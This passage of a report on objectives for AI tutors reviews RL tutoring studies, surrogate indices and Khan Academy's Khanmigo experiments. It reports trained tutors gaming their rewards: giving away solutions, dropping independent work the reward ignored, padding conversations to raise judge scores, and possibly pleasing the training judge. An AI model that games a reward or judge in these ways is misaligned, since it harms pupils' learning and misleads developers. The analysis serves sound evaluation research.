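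A conversation earns this reward only if a judge model finds that everything the tutor stated was correct and that the tutor neither gave away the solution nor left only a trivial step. If the conversation fails either check, the tutor gets a fixed penalty, however much the student gained. The reward for a positive gain also shrinks when the tutor uses too many words.

One might expect the new test to make the gates unnecessary, since stating the answer no longer helps. To find out, the researchers trained versions of a small Eduardo with one part of the method missing. The last column gives the share of tutoring moments at which a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's message to a human teacher's:

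| Training method | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's messages left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave the solution about twice as often, with almost no effect on the gain. Giving the solution no longer increased the reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training didn't discourage it. The 13 per cent in the third row is unreliable because 40 per cent of those conversations broke off early. The researchers also trained only one tutor for each row, so small differences may be due to chance.

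Even with the gates, the small tutor gave away the solution in 31 per cent of test conversations. The largest version did so in 9 per cent, the same as before its training. The tests used a different judge from the one used in training, and the gates could block only what the training judge detected.

Studies are also hard to compare because they use different judges, problems and instructions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29.3 per cent of conversations before they trained it as a tutor. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, the same original model did so in 93 per cent of conversations, and the tutor they trained from it in 83 per cent. A developer who wants to compare two tutors has to run both through the same test.

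### What the reward taught Eduardo to do

The reward does not specify a teaching method, so changes in Eduardo's behaviour show which methods earn it. In the largest version, the share of teaching moves that asked the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent, and the share that were guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 per cent. The share that supplied answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 per cent, which was the intended effect of the gates. These changes make sense because the student could use only its own words in the test.

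But Eduardo also stopped setting independent work, which fell to 0.0 per cent. A good tutor gradually withdraws its help so that the pupil learns to manage alone. The benefit appears over many problems, but Eduardo's reward covered only one, so time spent on independent work earned it nothing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an outcome omitted from the reward declines in this way. For the fractions tutor this would be a serious loss, because a pupil who never practises alone is poorly prepared to use fractions in a kitchen.

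Encouragement, which the reward also ignored, stayed rare, at 1.7 per cent of moves before training and 2.0 per cent afterwards.

Better instructions can also improve a model's teaching without further training. *The Assistance Dilemma* compares Eduardo with larger commercial models on TutorMoments, a benchmark that continues real tutoring conversations with a simulated student. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models scored between 0.31 and 0.48 for pushing the student to reason rigorously, and Eduardo scored 0.44. When the researchers added the benchmark's criteria to the instructions, the three commercial models scored between 0.79 and 0.92, and Eduardo scored 0.67. Those higher scores are flattering because the instructions included the criteria used for grading. Still, the maker of the fractions tutor should test how much clear instructions improve its teaching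 before paying for training. Eduardo did use far less computation per message, so a pupil would wait less for each reply.

### Eight qualities of a conversation

Rather than a learning gain, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, reward eight qualities of the tutoring itself. A judge model reads the finished conversation and scores how far the tutor:

- taught correct mathematics
- avoided giving away the answer too early
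- covered every step and brought the problem to a proper close
- kept the amount of information manageable
- led the student with questions
- prompted the student to reflect on its own reasoning
- adapted to what the student understood
- encouraged the student

If the tutor leaves the problem unfinished, all eight scores become zero. This stops the tutor from scoring well for pleasant conversation alone.

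The researchers had good reason not to add up the eight scores, since summed rewards can let an easy one crowd out a hard one. For each problem, the tutor holds eight conversations with a simulated student who starts from the same knowledge each time. The method standardises each quality separately across the eight, as NVIDIA's GDPO does, and then combines the results:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₈A₈

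Here A₁ is a conversation's standardised score on the first quality, and w₁ is the weight on that quality. Standardising prevents a quality from having more influence just because its scores are more widely spread.

Standardising can also exaggerate trivial differences. If seven conversations scored 0.90 for accuracy and the eighth scored 0.91, the eighth would look outstanding after standardising. The method therefore first rounds each quality score to one of five levels, which makes all eight conversations equal on accuracy.

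The weights are equal by default, but the formula allows them to depend on the state of the simulated student. A developer could, for example, give encouragement more weight when the student has little perseverance. The idea is attractive because struggling and bored students need different things from a tutor, but the paper's component-by-component tests do not include weights that vary this way, so they provide no evidence that it works.

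In those tests, neither the eight qualities nor the reward accounted for the pupil's time. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, which gave the tutor more chances to ask, adapt and reflect. After other improvements, the researchers added a mild penalty for length. Conversations shrank from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and the average score rose slightly, to 92.9, although the scores for guiding questions and adapting fell.

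The judge that produced these scores had also supplied the rewards, so the tutor might only have learned to produce responses that this judge scores highly. Scores from an outside evaluator, Gemini-3.1-Pro, were lower but rose by a similar amount, from 69.1 before training to 84.2 after. This evaluator was not fully independent, because another Gemini model had labelled the judge's training examples.

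Teachers provided a better check by comparing pairs of conversations without knowing which tutor had produced each. Counting a tie as half, they preferred the trained tutor to the original model 66 per cent of the time, but to two general models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, only 43 and 41 per cent of the time. The teachers agreed with the judge on 82 per cent of another 300 pairs, but on only 69 per cent of the pairs where the two conversations were close in quality. Close comparisons matter most late in training, when all the conversations are fairly good.

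PEARL's reward has the most dimensions of any discussed here, but nearly all of them describe the tutor's conduct. The encouragement score, for example, measures whether the tutor was kind about mistakes, so a tutor can score well even if the pupil ends up disliking the subject. On Adak and colleagues' five-level ladder of evidence, a judgement of teaching quality belongs on the second level.

### Memory and the chance of staying

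In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) worked with MaiMemo, a vocabulary app with more than two million daily users, on a tutor that chooses which English word a learner should study next. The tutor's objective accounts for dropout, because a learner who quits early gains nothing from later lessons.

The reward for each step has two parts:

reward = (1 − p) + β(h₂ − h₁)

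The first part of the reward is for new knowledge. The tutor estimates p, the probability that the learner could already recall the word, and the reward is higher for an unfamiliar or forgotten word than for a familiar one. The second part is for retention. It is the increase in the half-life of the learner's memory, from h₁ before the step to h₂ after it, multiplied by a weight, β. Suppose a learner has a 40 per cent chance of recalling a word and a review lengthens the half-life from seven days to ten. If β were 0.1, the reward would be 0.6 for new knowledge plus 0.3 for retention.

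The tutor also has to consider later steps. The usual method multiplies future rewards by a constant γ, often 0.99. Zhai and colleagues replace the constant with the estimated probability that the learner will continue after this step:

value of a step = its reward + chance of staying × expected value of the next step

If every step were alike, the total value would be the reward per step divided by the chance of leaving. Suppose one tutor presents hard new words, with a reward of 0.9 per step, and 2 per cent of learners leave after each step. Its value is 0.9 / 0.02, or 45. A gentler tutor has a reward of 0.6 per step and loses 1 per cent of learners, so its value is 60. With a constant γ of 0.99, the harder tutor would have the higher value, 90 against 60, because the calculation would ignore the learners it drives away.

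Multiplying the chance that a learner stays in the app by how much she learns treats engagement as a precondition. Keeping her there is valuable only if she goes on to learn. A tutor that held her attention with easy words she already knew would score low, because she would be likely to stay but would learn almost nothing.

The data came from 33,700 learners and contained more than 23 million records, each of a single word studied between January 2022 and September 2023. The app had picked these learners' words at random, which helps because the records include choices that a sensible scheduler would never make. The researchers used half of the learners' records to build a statistical simulator that predicts what learners will recall, how quickly they will forget it and whether they will stop. They trained the tutor entirely on this simulator.

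For the final test, they built a second simulator using data from another 40 per cent of the learners. A thousand simulated learners had 28 days to master 1,000 words, with 150 steps a day. With the new tutor, 31.1 per cent finished and the group averaged 55.9 per cent on the exam. With DRL-SRS, a reinforcement-learning scheduler and the strongest competing method, the figures were 11.2 and 22.4 per cent. With a simpler rule that always chose the word the learner was least likely to know, nearly everyone had dropped out by about day 20.

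Removing the learner's chance of staying from the calculation did more damage than removing any other part. Removing the reward for retaining words did less damage, but one simulated learner's record shows how it hurt. Without that reward, the tutor had introduced 326 words by the seventh day, compared with 288 with it. So many words then needed relearning that the tutor had introduced only 691 by the end, compared with 781, and the learner scored 51.8 on the exam instead of 63.2.

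This evaluation tested the tutor on simulated learners, and their exam results were simulated too. The second simulator calculated each learner's chance of recalling each word and used those probabilities to generate answers at random. Using different learners' records guards against overfitting to the first simulator, but both simulators share the same design. In particular, both assume that memory fades with a half-life, and other forgetting curves can give very different predictions after a few weeks.

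The records are also unreliable because the app asks learners whether they know a word and doesn't check their answer. A learner who wrongly thinks she knows "ubiquitous" is counted as having recalled it. A live trial with a proper vocabulary test would resolve much of the uncertainty, and MaiMemo has enough users to run one.

### A five-month course in Taipei

Chung and colleagues ran a trial with real pupils in a Python course in Taipei. The groups differed only in the order of their practice problems, so the trial isolates the effect of the adaptive sequence unusually well. It does not measure the value of the chatbot, which both groups used.

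Chung and colleagues' estimate of each pupil's mastery covered where she started, how far she could get and how fast she was learning. Recording only right and wrong answers would have shown no learning at all, because beginners in programming almost always make at least a small mistake on the first try, such as leaving out a bracket.

The system combines several signals about each pupil, but its only objective is mastery of the material. It has no separate reward for motivation or transfer.

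The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part. The researchers excluded pupils for reasons such as dropout and suspected cheating, using rules they had largely set beforehand. Dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups, so it is unlikely to explain the result. External graders marked the final exam. The adaptive group's lead of 0.15 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 56th percentile.

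The paper adds that, by some estimates, 0.15 standard deviations equals six to nine months of schooling, a striking claim for a five-month course. The difference in exam scores is more informative than this conversion, which assumes that a year of school usually adds 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Such rates vary with age, subject and test, and a voluntary programming course may not resemble the classes used to estimate them. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

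According to The Hechinger Report, pupils with the adaptive sequence also practised for about an hour on each module, at least twice as long as the comparison group. The researchers attribute the gain to this extra time, and holding pupils' attention for another half hour is an achievement in itself. But the trial can't show whether the adaptive problems taught more per minute. The gap might have closed if teachers had persuaded the other pupils to practise for an hour too.

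Beginners benefited most, while pupils who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed order. All the pupils had volunteered, many were highly motivated, and a certificate that counted towards university applications gave them a reason to persist. The literacy platform, which nearly half the children never opened, had none of these advantages.

### Simulated students and real ones

The five studies differ most in who did the learning and how the researchers tested it:

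| Study | What training aimed at | Learners in the evaluation | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Solve rate and judged teaching | A language model | The same problem, with the conversation in view |
| *The Assistance Dilemma* | Learning gain, with two gates | Language models | A new version of the problem, and scores for the teaching |
| Chang and colleagues | Eight judged qualities | Language models playing students | Judgements of the conversation |
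| Zhai and colleagues | New words, lasting memory and the chance of staying | 1,000 statistical learners | A simulated exam after 28 days |
| Chung and colleagues | Estimated mastery | 770 pupils | A written exam after five months |

Only the last study shows that people learned more. A language model that plays a student does not learn in the ordinary sense, because its weights stay fixed. It can use what is written in the conversation, but it returns to its earlier state once the conversation is gone. It also cannot forget over twelve weeks, so it cannot show sustained comprehension. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that showing real learning would require a delayed test of transfer.

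Such a student's gains can also be a poor measure of tutor quality. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, competent tutors all produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29, but two weak tutors that gave away the solution in more than 80 per cent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the gain apparently came from the student attempting the problem, whatever the tutor did. The paper therefore bases its claims about teaching quality on other benchmarks.

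Researchers disagree about how to make these simulated students more realistic. *The Assistance Dilemma* gives the model no character to play, so its mistakes are real, but they are those of a language model rather than a twelve-year-old who thinks 1/8 is more than 1/4. Chang and colleagues give the model a character, specifying what the student knows and levels of attention, perseverance and other traits. When human experts saw one of its replies next to a real pupil's, they identified the real one 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is a good result for a single reply, but a whole term of replies would be a much harder test.

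The simulated students also rarely showed frustration or lost interest. Chang and colleagues used a language model to label the behaviour of their own simulated student and two earlier ones. It found these reactions in 2.9 per cent of their student's turns and 0.0 per cent of the earlier two's. Tutors trained with such students have little chance to learn what makes a pupil disengage. In the Eedi trial, human tutors often had to change LearnLM's pace to avoid frustrating real pupils.

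A tutor trained with one simulated student may also adapt to that student's peculiarities. Chang and colleagues tested their tutor with all three simulated students, and it scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than the original model. This suggests that the gains don't depend on the particular student, but all three were language models and may share the same faults.

MaiMemo's statistical learners forget and quit at rates taken from real people, but they can't hold a conversation or explain an answer. A developer could add the same forgetting and quitting to a simulated student that can talk. The combination would still need testing against real pupils, because even if each part is accurate alone, together they could be wrong about how, say, a confusing explanation affects a student's wish to continue.

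None of the five studies measures far transfer. *The Assistance Dilemma* comes closest to measuring any transfer, with a near-transfer problem that differs from the lesson only in its numbers or story. None of the main tests measures whether learners want to continue once the certificate or the app is gone. Zhai and colleagues predict whether a learner stays, and Chung and colleagues record how long learners practise, but both are behavioural engagement, which can have many causes. The Taipei exam may have tested some retention, since any questions on the first modules concerned work from months earlier, but it can't show what the pupils still knew by the autumn.

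For the fractions tutor, simulated students are most useful for rejecting bad versions. A tutor that gives away answers or makes arithmetic mistakes will usually do so with a simulated student too, and the maker can find these faults overnight without wasting a child's time. Versions that pass may differ by only a few hundredths in simulated gain, which is too little to rank them. The maker should give those versions to randomly chosen classes and compare the pupils' scores on unaided tests.

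## Early indicators of outcomes that come late

Classroom trials can show which version of the fractions tutor teaches best, but the test of sustained comprehension comes twelve weeks after a pupil's last session. A developer that adjusts the tutor every week needs a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the effect of a change on a later outcome.

Predicting the effect of a change is harder than predicting an outcome. Pupils who hand in neat homework may do well on the delayed test, so neatness would help forecast their scores, but a tutor that taught neatness would not raise those scores.

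### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated when a surrogate can stand in for the outcome. For the fractions tutor, once the maker knows a pupil's surrogate score, learning which version of the tutor she used must tell it nothing more about her delayed score. In symbols,

Y ⊥ W | S, X

Y is the delayed score, W is the version of the tutor, S is the surrogate, and X is whatever the maker knew about the pupil beforehand, such as last year's marks. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

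The condition fails if the tutor affects the delayed score other than through the surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smaller school classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores do not fully capture.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a surrogate can also fail even when the whole effect passes through it, because something unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the later outcome. For example, a parent who helps every evening raises a pupil's score tomorrow and her score next term. Past data then overstate how much tomorrow's score affects next term's, so the maker of a tutor that raises tomorrow's score expects too large a gain next term.

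### The surrogate index

Athey and her co-authors combine several early measures into one prediction, which they call a surrogate index. The method needs two sets of data. In a current experiment, the maker knows which tutor each pupil used and how she did on the early measures, but has no delayed scores yet. For earlier pupils it has both the early measures and the delayed scores, and it does not need to know which tutor they used. The calculation has three steps:

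1. Using the earlier pupils, fit a formula that predicts the delayed score from the early measures and the pupil's background.
2. Apply the formula to every pupil in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for pupils with the old tutor from the average for pupils with the new one.

If the formula is a weighted sum, this amounts to

predicted effect = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

where each e is the new tutor's effect on one early measure and each b is that measure's weight in the formula. Suppose the early measures are correctness on the next problem, with a weight of 0.2, and an unaided explanation, with a weight of 0.4. A new tutor that raises them by 10 and 7.5 points should raise the delayed score by 2 + 3, or 5 points.

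The prediction is right on average under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing unmeasured influences both which tutor a pupil gets and how well she does. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the early measures together meet Prentice's condition.
- Comparability: pupils with the same background and early scores have the same average delayed score in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues state this more strictly, for the whole spread of delayed scores.

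Neither data set contains both the tutor version and the delayed score, so the maker can't check the assumptions until it has the delayed scores from at least some experiments.

### A test on nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a programme whose long-term results they already had. In the 1980s, California's Greater Avenues to Independence programme helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its extra services. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

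The researchers set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They fitted the formula to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. For comparison, they also calculated the average effect up to each date, which would be the natural guess for someone who expected the early effect to last:

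| Quarters of data | Average effect so far, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true figure of 6.4, while the early effect was almost twice that figure. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly and the advantage then shrank. The index accounted for this because its formula reflected how strongly early work had predicted long-term employment in the other places.

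With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low. The researchers had the outcomes, so they could see why shorter records were inadequate. With three quarters or fewer, the programme still made a large difference to outcomes among people with the same early record, which violates surrogacy.

Six quarters is a sixth of nine years, and the same ratio would give two weeks for a twelve-week outcome, but it may not carry over to learning fractions. Employment in the first six quarters is also part of the nine-year average, whereas practice problems are not part of the delayed test. Athey and colleagues treat their result as one entry in a future "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

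### A tutor that hints at the next problem

Suppose that in the maker's past data, pupils who score ten points higher on the problem after a tutoring conversation also score five points higher on the delayed test. A new version of the tutor then ends each explanation with a hint about the next problem. If that problem is 1/4 + 1/6, the hint is "Next time, start by turning both fractions into twelfths." More pupils get the problem right, but they haven't had to find the common denominator themselves.

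| Tutor | Next problem | Predicted delayed score | Actual delayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| New | 70 | 55 | 50 |

The maker assigned pupils at random, so unconfoundedness holds, but surrogacy fails. If the new tutor's hint adds ten points to everyone's score on the next problem, a pupil who scores 70 with it knows about as much as one who scores 60 without it. Among pupils who scored 70, those with the old tutor would average 55 on the delayed test and those with the new one 50, so knowing the tutor still helps predict the delayed score. Comparability also fails, because the earlier pupils had no such hints.

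A second early measure would have reduced the error. If the hints don't improve unaided explanations, the index with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 predicts a gain of two points instead of five. Athey and colleagues make the same argument about advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but not when they are clickbait, and also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website makes the prediction less misleading. They suggest that using several tests could similarly limit the damage from teaching to the test. This would only partly solve the problem, because a tutor can also coach pupils in explanations.

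### The surrogate paradox

A change can also improve a surrogate but harm the outcome, which is called the surrogate paradox. In the Turkish trial, for example, GPT Base raised practice scores (the surrogate) but lowered exam scores (the outcome).

The paradox can arise even if higher early scores go with higher delayed scores for every pupil. Suppose a new version sets easier problems. Half the class are beginners, whose next-problem scores rise by 20 points, and each extra point raises their delayed test score by 0.1. The other half are more advanced and get bored and careless. Their next-problem scores fall by 10 points, which lowers their delayed scores by 0.5 per point. The average next-problem score rises by 5 points, but the average delayed score falls by 1.5, because it rises by 2 for the beginners and falls by 5 for the rest.

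The maker could predict this loss if it had recorded each pupil's starting level and fitted a separate weight for each group, but not if the groups differed in something it had never measured, such as how easily a pupil gets bored. Optimisation increases the risk, as Goodhart's law would suggest, because a maker that keeps every change that raises the surrogate will keep changes like this one.

### Mental effort as an early indicator

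Next-problem scores are easy to inflate, so the maker might prefer to look at how pupils think. *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pupils' mental effort in conversations with Khanmigo predicted success on the next problem. The researchers classified the pupil's part in each conversation as passive, active or constructive. Passive pupils guess, try to get the answer from the tutor or type "idk". Active pupils carry out the steps the tutor suggests, and constructive pupils add something, such as a reason or a specific question.

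An LLM judge did the sorting at scale. Its labels matched a human expert's in 87 to 94 per cent of 344 conversations, depending on the category, about as often as two experts agreed with each other. The researchers then applied the judge to roughly 211,000 problems on which pupils in six American school districts had used the tutor. Pupils were passive in 72 per cent of cases, active in 22 per cent, constructive in 0.7 per cent and off topic in the rest.

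The researchers compared conversations by the same pupil, so that abler pupils would not distort the result, and adjusted for the skill and the pupil's earlier work on it. Pupils were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem on the same skill right after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. The difference between active and constructive conversations was not statistically significant, since even the larger of the two samples had only 503 constructive conversations.

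Pupils also used the tutor on about two-thirds of those next problems. The researchers adjusted for this, but some of the apparent learning may still reflect further help from the tutor. They also did not assign pupils to think hard, so a pupil may have talked more and answered more accurately on some days because she was well rested. Weatherholtz and colleagues leave mixed practice and later assessments to future research.

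For the fractions tutor, this evidence supports only one step in the argument. The maker would still need to show that success on the next problem leads to success twelve weeks later, and that explanations prompted by the tutor bring the same benefit as explanations pupils volunteer. Randomised comparisons of tutor versions, such as Khan Academy's live experiments, are better suited to testing the second point.

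### Practice time and outside tests

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026) used three years of records on more than 200,000 pupils to compare practice on Khan Academy's exercises with results on an outside test. Classes that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 standard deviations in mathematics compared with no practice, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. The gains were roughly proportional to practice time, and the researchers project a gain of 0.085 standard deviations at the recommended 30 minutes a week.

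The study was not randomised, but its design removes some obvious sources of error. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that the researchers measured each pupil's exposure by the average practice time of her classmates, leaving out her own. A pupil's sudden enthusiasm for mathematics therefore couldn't count as an effect of the software. They also compared the same pupils and teachers across years. Changes in mathematics practice were not associated with changes in reading scores, though they might have been if teaching had improved in general. Something else that improved only mathematics in the same years could still explain part of the gain.

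Yamkovenko, a co-author of the study, works for Khan Academy, and Emma Brunskill sits on Khan Academy's research advisory board. In Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026), Brunskill says she had expected pupils to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited. The data showed no such threshold, so a maker that sets a minimum level of use should treat it as a practical goal rather than the point where learning begins.

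She also advises teachers to track skills mastered instead of hours. Stronger pupils gained most when benefits were measured by time, partly because they got through more skills, but the benefits were more even when measured by skills.

Turning these figures into a formula for a new tutor would be a mistake. If cartoons doubled a class's practice time to 13.2 hours, the formula would predict a further gain of 0.031 standard deviations, even if pupils spent the extra time watching the cartoons. The data also come from 2021 to 2023, when the software consisted mainly of problem sets and videos. Brunskill describes conversation with generative AI as a very different type of instruction whose effect is an open question.

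### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems face the same delay in outcomes, but they offer far more experiments to learn from. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, with 15 online platforms represented. The standard problem was to use a week of clicks, replies and return visits to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users six months later.

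The participants largely agreed that effects seldom reverse direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same measure, was often hard to improve on. Participants distrusted elaborate indices because nobody could explain why they had changed.

The known reversals cluster in particular kinds of change, including pricing, aggressive charging in games and the quality of content. The quality cases are the most relevant to a tutor:

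| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and some other low-quality content | Activity was higher after one month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and was higher after three months |

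A tutor that stops giving away answers resembles these changes, because pupils may like it less at first and benefit later. The tutor's maker can therefore take little reassurance from the 95 per cent figure. Two months is also short compared with Facebook's two years, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce.

Predicting the late outcome can work better than maximising an early one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways to choose which customers to target. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

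### How return visits bring engagement back

In most of these examples, the late outcome is also behavioural engagement, so even a perfect surrogate for it has the weaknesses of an engagement target. Return visits over long periods reveal some harms that clicks miss, as Facebook's clickbait experiment shows, but people also return because they can no longer manage without the product.

For a tutor, frequent return visits can even be a sign of poor learning, because a pupil who has mastered fractions has less reason to come back than one who needs help with every worksheet. If the maker fits its index to return visits, the weights will favour whatever keeps pupils coming back, and a tutor that makes pupils dependent may score higher than one that teaches them well. Checking the predictions against actual return visits would not expose the mistake, because the predictions would be accurate.

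Return visits are also easy to produce. One workshop participant described a company finding that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sending notifications every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. The maker can record return visits to see whether pupils have stopped using the tutor, but it should fit the index to the unaided test.

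### When to trust a surrogate

The fractions tutor's best early indicator is probably a short version of the delayed test, taken on paper two weeks after the last session, without hints from the tutor or any other help. It is closer to the outcome than a practice score. Recalling something strengthens the memory of it, so the early test could itself alter later scores. To check, the maker should give it to a random half of the pupils and compare the two halves' scores at twelve weeks.

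Before relying on the early test, the maker should have:

- several randomised trials that ran the full twelve weeks, on the kind of change it now wants to judge. An index that works for reminders may fail for explanations.
- at least one trial in which a change did harm. Companies usually stop bad experiments early, so their records say more about predicting gains than losses.
- evidence that the version of the tutor adds nothing to the prediction once the early score is known. This is Prentice's condition, and the maker can test it when the delayed scores arrive.

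Comparing effects across many small trials can make a worthless surrogate look good. If one group happens to get stronger pupils, its early and delayed scores both rise, so the two effects appear related even when no tutor made any difference. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy in which the maker randomly splits each trial's pupils into two halves, then takes the early effect from one half and the delayed effect from the other. The tutor's real effect is present in both halves, but chance differences between the groups in one half don't carry over to the other.

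A surrogate index often gives an estimate with a narrower margin of error than the delayed scores would, but that margin doesn't include the risk that the index's assumptions are wrong.

Some signs should prompt the maker to refit the formula:

- Predictions miss in the same direction in two or three trials running.
- Early measures that used to rise together come apart, for instance when next-problem scores improve and explanations do not.
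- The tutor gets a new language model or a new way of helping, or a different group of pupils starts to use it.
- Early scores move outside the range of the data behind the formula.

Refitting won't fix a measure that the tutor can inflate. If hints caused the error, new data would lower the weight on next-problem scores, but the next version could give stronger hints. The maker should then change the measure, for instance by choosing the next problem after the conversation ends. If it can run only one twelve-week trial a year, it should test the change that raised the surrogate most, because past data offer the least guidance about unusually large early gains.

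## Feedback loops that check the objective

The maker of the fractions tutor has fast measures that can mislead it, and slow ones that arrive after it has already changed the tutor again. It can use both if it decides in advance which kind of evidence may change which part of the system. Three feedback loops would cover most of what it needs:

| Loop | Evidence | Time to a result | What the result may change |
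|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiments | Logged behaviour and the next problem | One to two weeks | A prompt, a model or a step in the software |
| Delayed tests | Unaided scores of randomly assigned pupils | About a term | The weights, the minimums and the choice of early measures |
| Independent studies | Exams and other outcomes outside the maker's control | A school year or more | The list of outcomes |

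The maker should not use a two-week experiment to decide which outcomes count, because it would be tempted to drop any outcome that a popular change had made worse. It can also undo a bad prompt the following week, but if it dropped motivation from the objective, it would have no measure left to reveal the mistake.

### Khan Academy's live experiments

Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe how Khan Academy tests changes to its chatbot Khanmigo. The team sorts its measures by how much it is willing to give up on each:

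| Type | Measures | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Next-item correctness, cognitive engagement | The team tries to raise these, and won't sacrifice them for secondary gains without analysis and justification |
| Secondary | Response time, mathematical errors, answers given away before the pupil's own attempt, turns per conversation, reading difficulty | The team tries to improve these, but accepts small losses in return for a primary gain |
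| Guardrail | Server errors, number of conversations | The team checks for faults that should end the experiment |

For its own exercises, Khan Academy mainly measures next-item correctness, the share of pupils who, after using Khanmigo on one question, correctly answer another question in the same exercise and session without its help. For a separate feature where pupils bring their own problems, it mainly measures cognitive engagement. The LLM judge from Weatherholtz and colleagues' study scores this engagement, and the team adjusts the results for the judge's known error rates.

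Before pupils see a change to Khanmigo, developers test it on stored conversations, such as 63 in which the tutor gave away the answer. The team used to improve the tutor mainly this way, but scores on these small sets soon passed 80 per cent, which left too little room to measure further gains. Stored conversations also can't show what a pupil would do next. The team now uses these sets only to check that a change is fit to show to pupils, then runs a live experiment for one or two weeks and launches the change if the metrics improve.

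Most of the improvements were small. In one experiment, the tutor was told which prerequisite skills a pupil was weak in and instructed to review them and show a worked example. Correctness on the next item rose by 2.74 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.46. Another experiment gave the tutor a summary of the pupil's recent attempts. The paper lists the resulting gain of 3.37 per cent as significant, but the margin of error was 3.79, so the true effect could be zero.

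The team ran more than 40 experiments in five months and reports cumulative gains of 10 per cent in next-item correctness and 14 per cent in cognitive engagement. These appear to be relative changes, in which case pupils who used to get 60 of every 100 next questions right would now get 66.

### Fewer answers, less engagement

One experiment with the tutor Khanmigo improved a secondary metric at the expense of a primary one. A component called the Math Agent checks the pupil's working before Khanmigo replies, and it also wrote guidance for the tutor. When the team cut back this guidance to make replies faster, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5 per cent less often, but cognitive engagement fell by 18.1 per cent.

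Udeshi and colleagues think the guidance had kept Khanmigo from following its main instructions, which forbid it to give away answers. Without the guidance, they think, the tutor became stricter, and engagement fell because pupils who wanted the answer kept asking for it. A pupil who once got her answer by typing "just tell me" might now type it four times, and the judge would count every message as passive. The team concluded that the new version was working more as intended.

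The longer conversations fit this explanation, but other experiments give some reason to doubt it. The dashes mark results that the paper does not list as significant:

| Change | Answers given away | Cognitive engagement | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less guidance from the Math Agent | −85.5% | −18.1% | +7.7% |
| Newer model for the tutor's replies | −96.7% | – | +9.9% |
| Tutor knows the pupil's level of mastery | −55.2% | – | +2.8% |
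| Newer model for the Math Agent | – | +19.3% | −3.5% |

If withholding answers were enough to lower engagement, the second change should have lowered it too. It may have done so, but by too little for the experiment to detect. But the discarded guidance may also have helped Khanmigo ask questions that made pupils think.

The team could test its explanation on pupils who had rarely asked for answers before the experiment. If engagement fell only because the tutor refused more requests, it should have barely changed among these pupils. If it fell as much among them as among the others, the team should consider restoring part of the guidance. The paper lists no significant change in next-item correctness for this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether pupils learned more or less.

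The table also shows why turns should stay a secondary metric. Conversations became longer when engagement fell and shorter when it rose.

### Pupils adapt to the tutor

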